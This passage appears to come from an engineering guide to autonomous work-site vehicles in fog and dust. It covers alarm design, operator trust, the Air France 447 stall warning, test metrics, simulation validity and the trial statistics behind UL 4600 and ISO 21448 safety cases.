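An operator therefore gets about 53 false alarms for each real one, and soon learns to expect that nothing is wrong. Detecting more hazards would hardly help, because even if every hazard set off an alarm, only 2 per cent of alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

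It also helps to operate the alarm only where hazards are common. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, an object was present in 10 per cent of situations like the site vehicle's. If the same alarm operated only in such situations, 68 per cent of its alarms would be real.

An alarm that is probably false can still justify slowing down or braking. Here the probability of a hazard is 1.9 per cent, well above the braking threshold of about 0.1 per cent in the earlier example. Software can respond to thousands of these alarms reliably, but a person would start to pay less attention. The vehicle should therefore slow down or brake automatically on weak evidence and alert the operator only when the evidence is stronger.

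A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, is meant to keep the operator's trust by separating strong evidence from weak. Suppose the builder adds a stricter threshold that 70 per cent of hazards but only 0.1 per cent of safe encounters exceed. The table gives the results for the same 100,000 encounters.

| Alarm | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state alarm | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
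| Graded alarm, "danger" | 70 | 100 | 41% |
| Graded alarm, "caution" | 25 | 4,895 | 0.5% |

Operators have good reason to take "danger" seriously. But a quarter of all hazards now produce only a "caution", and operators may start to ignore cautions because almost all of them are false alarms. We cannot tell from the arithmetic whether operators would do better overall, because that depends on how they respond to each level.

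*Dual-Task Performance Consequences* offers a good design for testing this. Student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while a cockpit display alerted them to conflicting air traffic. The experiments varied the alarm's threshold, its number of levels and how it signalled to the pilots. The second task matters because an alarm can improve people's responses to hazards while distracting them from their other work.

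### Relying too much and too little

Operators over-rely on a system when they accept wrong output and under-rely on it when they reject correct output. The same operator can do both. In the earlier calibration example, a stated confidence of 0.9 was about right in clear air but far too high in dust. An operator who always believed the stated confidence would over-rely on the system in dust, and after a few errors there might start rejecting correct detections in clear air.

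Kunze and colleagues draw on Lee and See (2004), who describe three aspects of appropriate trust. Calibration is how well a person's trust matches the system's ability. Resolution is how closely trust follows changes in that ability, and specificity is how well the person distinguishes between the system's parts. An overall reliability figure can help with calibration, but it doesn't show how the system's ability changes from moment to moment. In the fog experiment, trust varied with visibility only among drivers who had the display, even though drivers without it could see the fog on the screens around them.

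A live display improves trust only if its figures are well calibrated. In the calibration example, it would still show a confidence of 0.9 in dust, which would encourage the operator to rely on the system too much. If the builder has too few recordings in dust to check the confidence, it's better to show something the system can measure or calculate more directly, such as the range at which the lidar can detect a dark object.

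Explanations can also make people rely too much on a system. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions shown alone with predictions explained by a large language model. People relied more on the explained predictions, and much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. Overall accuracy did not meaningfully change. The most persuasive explanations also slowed people down, although the type of explanation accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in response time. A fluent explanation of what might be in the cloud could therefore slow the site vehicle's operator and make a wrong guess more convincing.

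Training can also encourage over-reliance, as it did with the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado. A highly reliable system can have a similar effect, because its users have good reason to focus on other things and may then miss a rare failure.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs the flight from the aircraft's recorders.

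The aircraft measured its speed with Pitot probes, tubes that face the airflow and sense its pressure. By 2:10:05, at about 35,000 feet, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes. The speed on the captain's display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the normal protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

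The computers had detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent, but they displayed no message that made this clear to the crew. The screen listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, in messages that changed rapidly. The speed displays were wrong for about a minute at most. During that time the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet and lost speed.

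The stall warning, a synthetic voice repeating "stall", started at 2:10:51 and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit at about 2:11:42, and the warning stopped within seconds. By then the wings were meeting the air at an angle of more than 40 degrees, and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute.

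The warning stopped because its software classed the angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. The vanes that measure the angle need enough airflow to work properly. This rule was meant to prevent false alarms, but in such a deep stall it meant that when the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. At least twice, he appears to have reacted by raising the nose, which silenced it. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

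The intermittent warning may have made it much harder for the captain to work out what was happening, but the silence was not the main cause of the crash. The crew had already failed to act on 54 seconds of continuous warning, and BEA judged that it was probably too late to recover the aircraft when the captain returned.

BEA gives several possible reasons why the crew did not act on the stall warning while it worked. They had little training in high-altitude stalls, no visual display confirmed the sound, and two brief warnings at the start may have seemed false. Other crews had also tended to think the stall warning was false in earlier incidents with faulty speed readings.

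The flight director, which shows crossbars that guide the pilot's control movements, may also have misled the pilots. The crossbars disappeared and came back several times. BEA believes that their return made them seem trustworthy, although they may have been guiding the pilot to make the wrong movements.

BEA asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display. It also recommended a review of how stall warnings work at very low speeds, according to the aviation magazine Flying.

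### "No valid data" must look different from "no danger"

When a warning sound stops, the operator cannot tell from the silence whether the danger has passed or the system has lost its data. The operator's display therefore needs to distinguish four situations.

| Situation | Picture | Sound | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensors cover the path and find nothing | Plain path, up to the limit of view | None | The situation changes |
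| The sensors detect a hazard | Marker on the hazard | Alarm | Valid readings show that the path is clear |
| The sensors cannot observe the path | Hatched area | One short tone | The sensors can observe it again |
| Data stop while a hazard is present | Marker stays, with the time since the last reading | Alarm continues until the operator mutes it | Valid readings show that the path is clear |

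Flight 447 falls into the last row. An alarm triggered by valid data should end only when valid data show that the danger is over. Invalid data need not start a new alarm, since an aircraft parked at the gate also measures less than 60 knots and a stall warning there would be useless.

The same rule applies to ordinary readings. A photoionisation detector cannot respond to carbon monoxide, so the screen should show "not measured" for that gas instead of 0 ppm. A frozen video frame can look like live video of a quiet road, so the screen should show the frame's age. The site vehicle's map should show hatching from 26 m onwards and mark the radar echo inside it.

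### Showing only an action when seconds count

Some designers would leave uncertainty off the screen when a person has only seconds to act, because few people can read and weigh probabilities that quickly. The collision-avoidance system on airliners, for example, instructs pilots to climb or descend without giving a probability.

Recent evidence from medicine partly supports this view. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children. In each case, the clinicians heard a report of about 90 seconds, then had 30 seconds to decide on treatment, including whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had either no AI help, a running summary of the findings from a simulated AI system, or that summary followed by risk estimates and recommendations. The system gave each clinician nine correct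 recommendations and three wrong ones.

In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that the first format had higher odds of a correct decision.

| Comparison | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, against no AI | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) | no |
| Summary and recommendations, against no AI | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) | yes |
| Summary and recommendations, against summary alone | 1.44 (0.96 to 2.14) | no |

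Neither kind of help measurably slowed the clinicians. Most preferred to have recommendations, although some thought these lacked nuance or could bias them.

It is unclear how much the recommendations themselves contributed. Decisions were about as accurate with wrong recommendations as with correct ones. In 134 of 408 decisions, the clinicians had moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. They were also experts and had about two minutes per case, far longer than the site vehicle's operator has before the vehicle would reach the object.

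In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter et al. tested decision aids with 27 pilots, who flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that told them how to respond. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When the displays were wrong, the pilots using them did worse than those with no aid, especially with command displays and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter et al. suggest that status displays may be preferable unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

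That condition is stricter than it needs to be, because the better format depends on how often the aid is right. Suppose that people respond correctly 95 per cent of the time when a command display is right and 40 per cent when it is wrong, and that the figures for a status display are 88 and 65 per cent. The command display then gives better results if the aid is right more than 78 per cent of the time. A builder could measure these four percentages in a simulator, but the aid's accuracy in an unidentified cloud is much harder to establish, which favours the status display there.

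The order of information matters too. Mastrianni and colleagues summarise three experiments with non-experts. In one, participants saw an AI prediction first, and they moved away from wrong predictions less when time was short. In another, they made their own decision first, and time pressure made them more likely to keep it. In the third, participants under time pressure answered faster and with similar accuracy when they saw the recommendation first. People in a hurry seem to stick with whatever came first, so the first line on the screen should be unlikely to be wrong.

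For the site vehicle, that line is "BRAKING". Braking is right whether the object is a pallet or a person, so the operator doesn't need a probability to accept it. After the vehicle has stopped, the operator may have to decide whether to drive around the object or send someone to move it. The right choice depends on what the object is and what is in the air, so the screen has to show how uncertain each identification is.

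## Test whether the whole system is reliable enough

A vehicle can fail as a whole even if its sensors, software and operator each pass their own tests. Suppose the site vehicle takes 0.6 seconds to recognise the cloud, 0.3 to decide to brake and 0.5 to apply the brakes. No single delay looks serious, but the vehicle travels 14 m before it starts to slow down. Testing therefore has to cover the parts and then the whole:

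1. List the conditions the vehicle may meet, such as each obscurant's density, particle size and temperature, the light, and dirt on the sensors. Add the triggers that could make each one dangerous, such as a dark object just inside the edge of a cloud.
2. Set a pass level for each condition.
3. Test each sensor in real obscurants of measured density, with targets at known distances.
4. Test the software on degraded data, including degradation detection and the rules for unknown objects.
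5. Test the vehicle, the data link and the operator together.
6. Monitor the vehicles in use, and return to step 1 when they meet something that is not on the list.

ISO 21448 follows a similar order: sensing, planning, braking and steering, and finally the integrated system. Setting the pass levels before the first test matters because testers may otherwise be tempted to choose whatever level the vehicle reached.

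### What to measure

A count of missed detections is of little use unless the builder sets a required range. At 3.6 m/s, the speed limit derived earlier from the fog-chamber test, the site vehicle needs 4 m to stop and a 2 m margin, so it must detect a dark object from at least 6 m away. A first detection at 5 m counts as a miss. In clear air at 10 m/s, the required range is 23.7 m. The builder should report the share of misses separately for each obscurant and visibility.

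The next measure is how long the system takes, from the onset of degradation, to detect it and to alert the operator. Timing starts when the obscurant comes into view, which the test team can establish with a separate camera beside the route. The site vehicle must start braking when an unidentified cloud is 31 m away. If the cloud drifts towards the vehicle at 2 m/s, the gap closes at 12 m/s, so a detector that needs 0.5 seconds must have the cloud in view by the time it is 37 m away.

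Calibration needs to be measured separately for each obscurant. About 140 independent detections with a stated confidence near 0.9 are enough to estimate the share of correct detections to within 5 percentage points.

False stops also need separate figures for each condition, because the rate in dust can be much higher than an average that seems acceptable. If a vehicle averages one false stop in ten hours, and dust is present for 2 per cent of that time and causes all the false stops, the rate in dust is five an hour.

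The operator's score is the share of trials answered correctly before the deadline. Trials should be unannounced and take place during ordinary shifts, with the usual link delay and other vehicles to supervise, because operators who expect a test will be unusually alert. "Can't tell" should count as correct when the screen doesn't show enough to decide.

### A model acceptance table

NHTSA's July 2026 letter to Tesla is a useful starting point for an acceptance table. Besides the response times mentioned earlier, the agency requests maximum detection distance, maximum classification distance and the accuracy of relative speed, each in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. The letter sets no pass levels, so the levels below are proposals for the site vehicle.

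| Figure requested by NHTSA | Proposed pass level for the site vehicle |
|---|---|
| Maximum detection distance | At least 6 m for a dark object at 30 m visibility and 3.6 m/s |
| Maximum classification distance | No minimum, because the vehicle also brakes for unknown objects |
| Accuracy of relative speed | Error below 0.5 m/s, a third of walking speed |
| Time from obscurant in view to recognition | 0.5 s, with the cloud still at least 31 m away |
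| Time from recognition to a decision | 0.1 s |
| Time from recognition to the operator's alert | 0.5 s |
| Time from alert to disengagement | The vehicle stays in control until it has stopped |
| Braking or steering before disengagement | The vehicle brakes without waiting for the operator |

Two of NHTSA's requirements for Tesla are worth copying. Where a condition varies in severity, Tesla must state the visibility or fog density behind each figure. If it has no figure, it must describe the performance it expects and explain why. These rules would prevent a builder from claiming only that a system "works in fog" or leaving out conditions for which it has no figures.

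The investigation includes airborne dust, but the request for distances covers only fog, smoke and glare. A work site also needs a column for dust, and preferably one for each common type of dust.

NHTSA also asks for counts of true and false positives and negatives. All four are necessary because degradation is rare. If 100 of 10,000 test clips show degraded visibility, a detector that never gives a warning is right 99 per cent of the time.

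Tesla's figures are not yet available for comparison. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) kept the August deadline for the distances and intervals but gave Tesla until 23 September to report changes that reduced false braking.

### Chambers, field trials, recordings and simulation

No single test method can fill the whole table.

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
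|---|---|---|
| Fog or dust chamber | Real sensors in an obscurant of measured density | Short distances and few types of obscurant |
| Field trial | Real dust, ground and light | Density changes constantly, and rare conditions may not occur |
| Recorded bad weather | The same data can test every software version | The recorded vehicle does not react when the software brakes |
| Simulation | Thousands of dangerous encounters at no risk | Results depend on the models of the obscurant and the sensors |
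| Injected faults | The exact start and type of each fault are known | The results do not show how often a real cloud causes the fault |

The French fog chamber described earlier is 30 m long, too short for the site vehicle's 35 m line of sight. A builder could test the last 15 m in the chamber and the full distance in a field trial.

Simulated fog can be consistent across sensors if the simulation uses the same fog density for all of them. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) describes software that converts a chosen visibility into an extinction coefficient and applies it to camera images and lidar scans. For each laser beam, the software keeps the stronger of the echoes from the object and the fog. This resembles a lidar in strongest-return mode, so it may be wrong for a lidar that reports the last return.

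The software estimates distances from the camera image, which introduces another error. In a test on road scenes, the typical error was 3.9 m. With an extinction coefficient of 0.1 per metre, an error that large changes the light reaching the camera by a factor of almost 1.5. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* also notes that lidar fog simulation has no established standard. One simple model was designed to reproduce measurements from a 30 m fog chamber, so agreement with that chamber would be weak evidence that the model is accurate at longer distances.

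Other simulated tests leave out part of the problem. In *MSC-Bench* (2025), many corruptions affect only the camera or only the lidar, whereas a real cloud often affects both. *FogDrive* (2026), a dataset made in a driving simulator, applies three calibrated densities of fog to the camera and lidar but leaves the radar data clean. Clean radar data is reasonable for the fog itself, but it omits the effects of water and dirt on the radar's cover. The current release also has no labelled pedestrians.

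Labels such as "moderate fog" can hide large gaps between test levels. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) uses extinction coefficients of 0.005, 0.06 and 0.2 per metre for light, moderate and heavy fog, which correspond to visibilities of 600, 50 and 15 m. By the earlier range equation, the lidar would detect a dark object out to about 70, 24 and 11 m, so the benchmark doesn't test fog that would limit detection to a distance between 24 and 70 m.

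### Does artificial fog predict performance in real fog?

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares models that label every pixel of a camera image of a street. The models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of ordinary street images. The team scored them on Cityscapes images with 15 artificial corruptions, then on real images of fog, rain, snow and night from the ACDC dataset. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of scores would mean that the artificial scores predicted the differences between models perfectly.

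| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC overall | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers do not need to collect real images of such conditions, because artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy. The average correlation supports this for ranking models roughly, but the correlation for fog does not. Artificial snow accounts for about 75 per cent of the variation in models' performance in real snow (the squared correlation), while artificial fog accounts for only 12 per cent in real fog. Even artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did.

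A high correlation between results in artificial and real fog would not be enough either. If every model lost 10 points in artificial fog and 40 in real fog, the correlation could still be perfect. An acceptance test has to estimate how many objects the vehicle will miss, not just rank the models.

The artificial fog in this study was a flat overlay that ignored distance, so fog based on measured distances might predict better. Matching the look of real weather would not prove that it does. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in images, adjusts its artificial rain and snow to match statistics from real photographs, but states that this does not test whether models rank the same way in real weather.

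The builder can check the simulation directly against the paired haul-road recordings suggested earlier, made with and without dust. This involves adding artificial dust of the measured density to the clear recordings and comparing the system's misses with those in the real dust. Until the two agree, simulation is better suited to finding faults than to proving that the system meets the pass level.

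### Injecting faults into recorded data

Possenti and colleagues' toolkit adds faults to recorded sensor data. Of its 94 routines, 41 are for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. The routines imitate environmental effects (34), hardware faults (26), software faults (16), calibration errors (9) and combinations such as a cracked lens with condensation (9).

Faults that vary in strength have four levels, from mild to extreme. For example, one routine delays camera and lidar frames by 0.1 to 0.8 seconds and radar frames by 0.25 to 2 seconds. If the radar is moving toward a stationary object at 10 m/s, a frame that is 2 seconds old puts the object 20 m too far away.

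The toolkit schedules faults in bursts of consecutive frames and records the type, severity and affected part for each frame, so the team can measure exactly how long after a fault starts the system detects it. The toolkit also saves its random seeds, so the team can repeat the same faults after every software update and see whether the update made anything worse.

The routines imitate the symptoms of sensor degradation without simulating the physics that causes them. Possenti and colleagues have not calibrated the severity levels against degraded sensors, so "severe" does not correspond to a particular dust density. They recommend treating the results as "sensitivity evidence rather than as quantitative safety figures".

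The lidar fog routine weakens the returns and discards any from beyond 3.912 divided by the extinction coefficient, which is the visibility at a contrast limit of 2 per cent. With a coefficient of 0.1 per metre, the cutoff is 39 m, but the range equation gives a range of only 17.5 m for a dark object. Software could therefore detect an object in the altered data at a distance where the real lidar would receive nothing usable. Possenti and colleagues state that they use the cutoff to set severity, not to model the lidar's range.

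The toolkit also processes each sensor's data separately and allows at most one fault per frame. A user can schedule fog for all three sensors at once, but would have to match the densities by hand. Otherwise, the test could miss the common-cause failures that make a real cloud dangerous.

### How many trials are enough

If a system has a probability *p* of failing each independent trial, it will pass *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 299, that probability is just under 5 per cent. A run of 299 trials without a failure is therefore evidence, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 per cent.

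| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 59 | 93 |
| 1 per cent | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The builder must choose the number of trials and permitted failures in advance. Discarding an inconvenient failure, or continuing until 299 trials in a row pass, invalidates the confidence figure. Even a failure rate just under 1 per cent may be too high, because a vehicle that meets 20 clouds a day would fail about once every five days.

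A trial has to be a new encounter. At 10 frames per second, 299 frames cover only 30 seconds of one cloud.

Repeated runs in one chamber are not independent, because they share a fog machine, droplet sizes, targets and sensors. Suppose a team does 30 runs a day for ten days and has no failures. If each day's conditions completely determine its results, the team has 10 independent trials, not 300, and the failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If the chamber produces only water fog, more runs there would still provide no direct evidence about coarse dust.

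An average over all weather can also hide failures in a rare condition. Suppose 2 per cent of a vehicle's trips include dust, and it fails on 30 per cent of those trips but never on the others. Its overall failure rate is 0.6 per cent, which meets a 1 per cent target. It would also have a one in six chance of completing 299 randomly chosen trips without a failure, because only about six of them would include dust.

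The solution is to require 299 trials for each important condition, so four obscurants at three densities would need 3,588. A builder can reduce the number by concentrating on the conditions with the smallest safety margin, if field data support the calculation of that margin.

*When and How Severely* (2026), a study of AI driving models under sensor noise, found that a single noise limit for all situations was too strict in four of six driving scenarios. It proposes a separate limit for each scenario, with a confidence interval. It also warns that two disturbances with the same average error can carry different risks if one causes mostly mild failures and the other mostly severe ones.

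If events such as false stops occur independently and at a constant rate, as is commonly assumed, then seeing none in *T* hours shows that the rate is below about 3/*T* per hour. Thirty hours in dust without a false stop would show a rate below one in ten hours. However, false stops often cluster when the wind rises, so thirty hours in calm weather would be poor evidence.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* how an example in ISO 21448 applies this calculation to automatic emergency braking. The example requires false braking to be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. This is cautious, because most false braking does not cause a collision. If human-driven trucks on a site have one such collision in 20,000 hours, the driverless vehicles would need to run for 60,000 hours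 without false braking. A fleet of 20, with each vehicle running 6,000 hours a year, would take about half a year to do this.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for reducing this effort and found that none could fully replace field testing. The finding is more convincing because the study's funder, a car-parts supplier, would benefit from less testing.

### Scenarios nobody has listed

ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas: known and safe (area 1), known and hazardous (area 2), unknown and hazardous (area 3), and unknown and safe (area 4). The aim is to make areas 2 and 3 small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable.

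*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that generates layouts such as narrow passages or hidden obstacles and runs a vehicle through them in simulation. If the vehicle breaks a safety limit, the engineers have found an area 3 scenario, which moves to area 2 because it is now known. They then change the system until the scenario qualifies for area 1.

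A simulator can reveal unexpected combinations of conditions that somebody has already modelled. It might show that the camera fails when a low sun, thin dust and a dark pallet occur together, but it cannot supply the optical properties of a powder nobody has measured. Betschinske and colleagues report that, for unknown scenarios, ISO 21448 recommends exploring real-world conditions and testing fleets over long periods. The standard also requires field monitoring after release to check whether the original risk estimate was right.

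Field records can show roughly how incomplete the list is. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate the chance that the next cloud is of a new type, by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. If a site has recorded 300 clouds and six types have appeared once each, that chance is about 2 per cent. The estimate assumes that the site's work and materials stay the same, and it does not measure how dangerous the new cloud would be.

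### What a safety case must argue

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. UL's *Intent and key principles* mentions mining and agricultural vehicles, so the standard may suit a work site better than ISO 21448.

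The standard requires the argument to address certain topics, but it does not set a driving test with a fixed pass mark. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the standard gives criteria for assessing a safety case without dictating its form. The builder therefore has to justify each pass level.

For the site vehicle, the main claim might be that it will not hit a person when it meets an obscurant. Three narrower claims could support it:

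| Claim | Evidence | Assumption to check in use |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle recognises any obscurant that shortens its view | Timed chamber and field trials | New clouds affect the sensors in similar ways |
| It stops before entering an unidentified cloud | Braking trials with drifting clouds | The ground gives at least the tested grip |
| In known road dust, it can stop within its detection range | Trials with dark targets at each density | The dust and targets resemble those tested |

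Edge Case Research (2020), a company that works on the safety of autonomous systems, explains that UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators to check such assumptions in the field. One indicator for the site vehicle would be how often it fails to detect an object in dust until the object is less than 6 m away. A single verified case would be a reason to lower the speed limit while engineers investigate, even if nobody was hurt.

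The second claim covers many untested obscurants, because the vehicle can stop outside a cloud without identifying its contents. But it still depends on the first claim. A transparent flammable vapour may not affect the camera or the lidar, and the image-based detector described earlier can miss black smoke. Trials in fog and road dust cannot give a failure rate for either, and neither can ISO 21448 or UL 4600. The safety case should therefore list these substances as untested, and the vehicle should stay out of places where they could appear.
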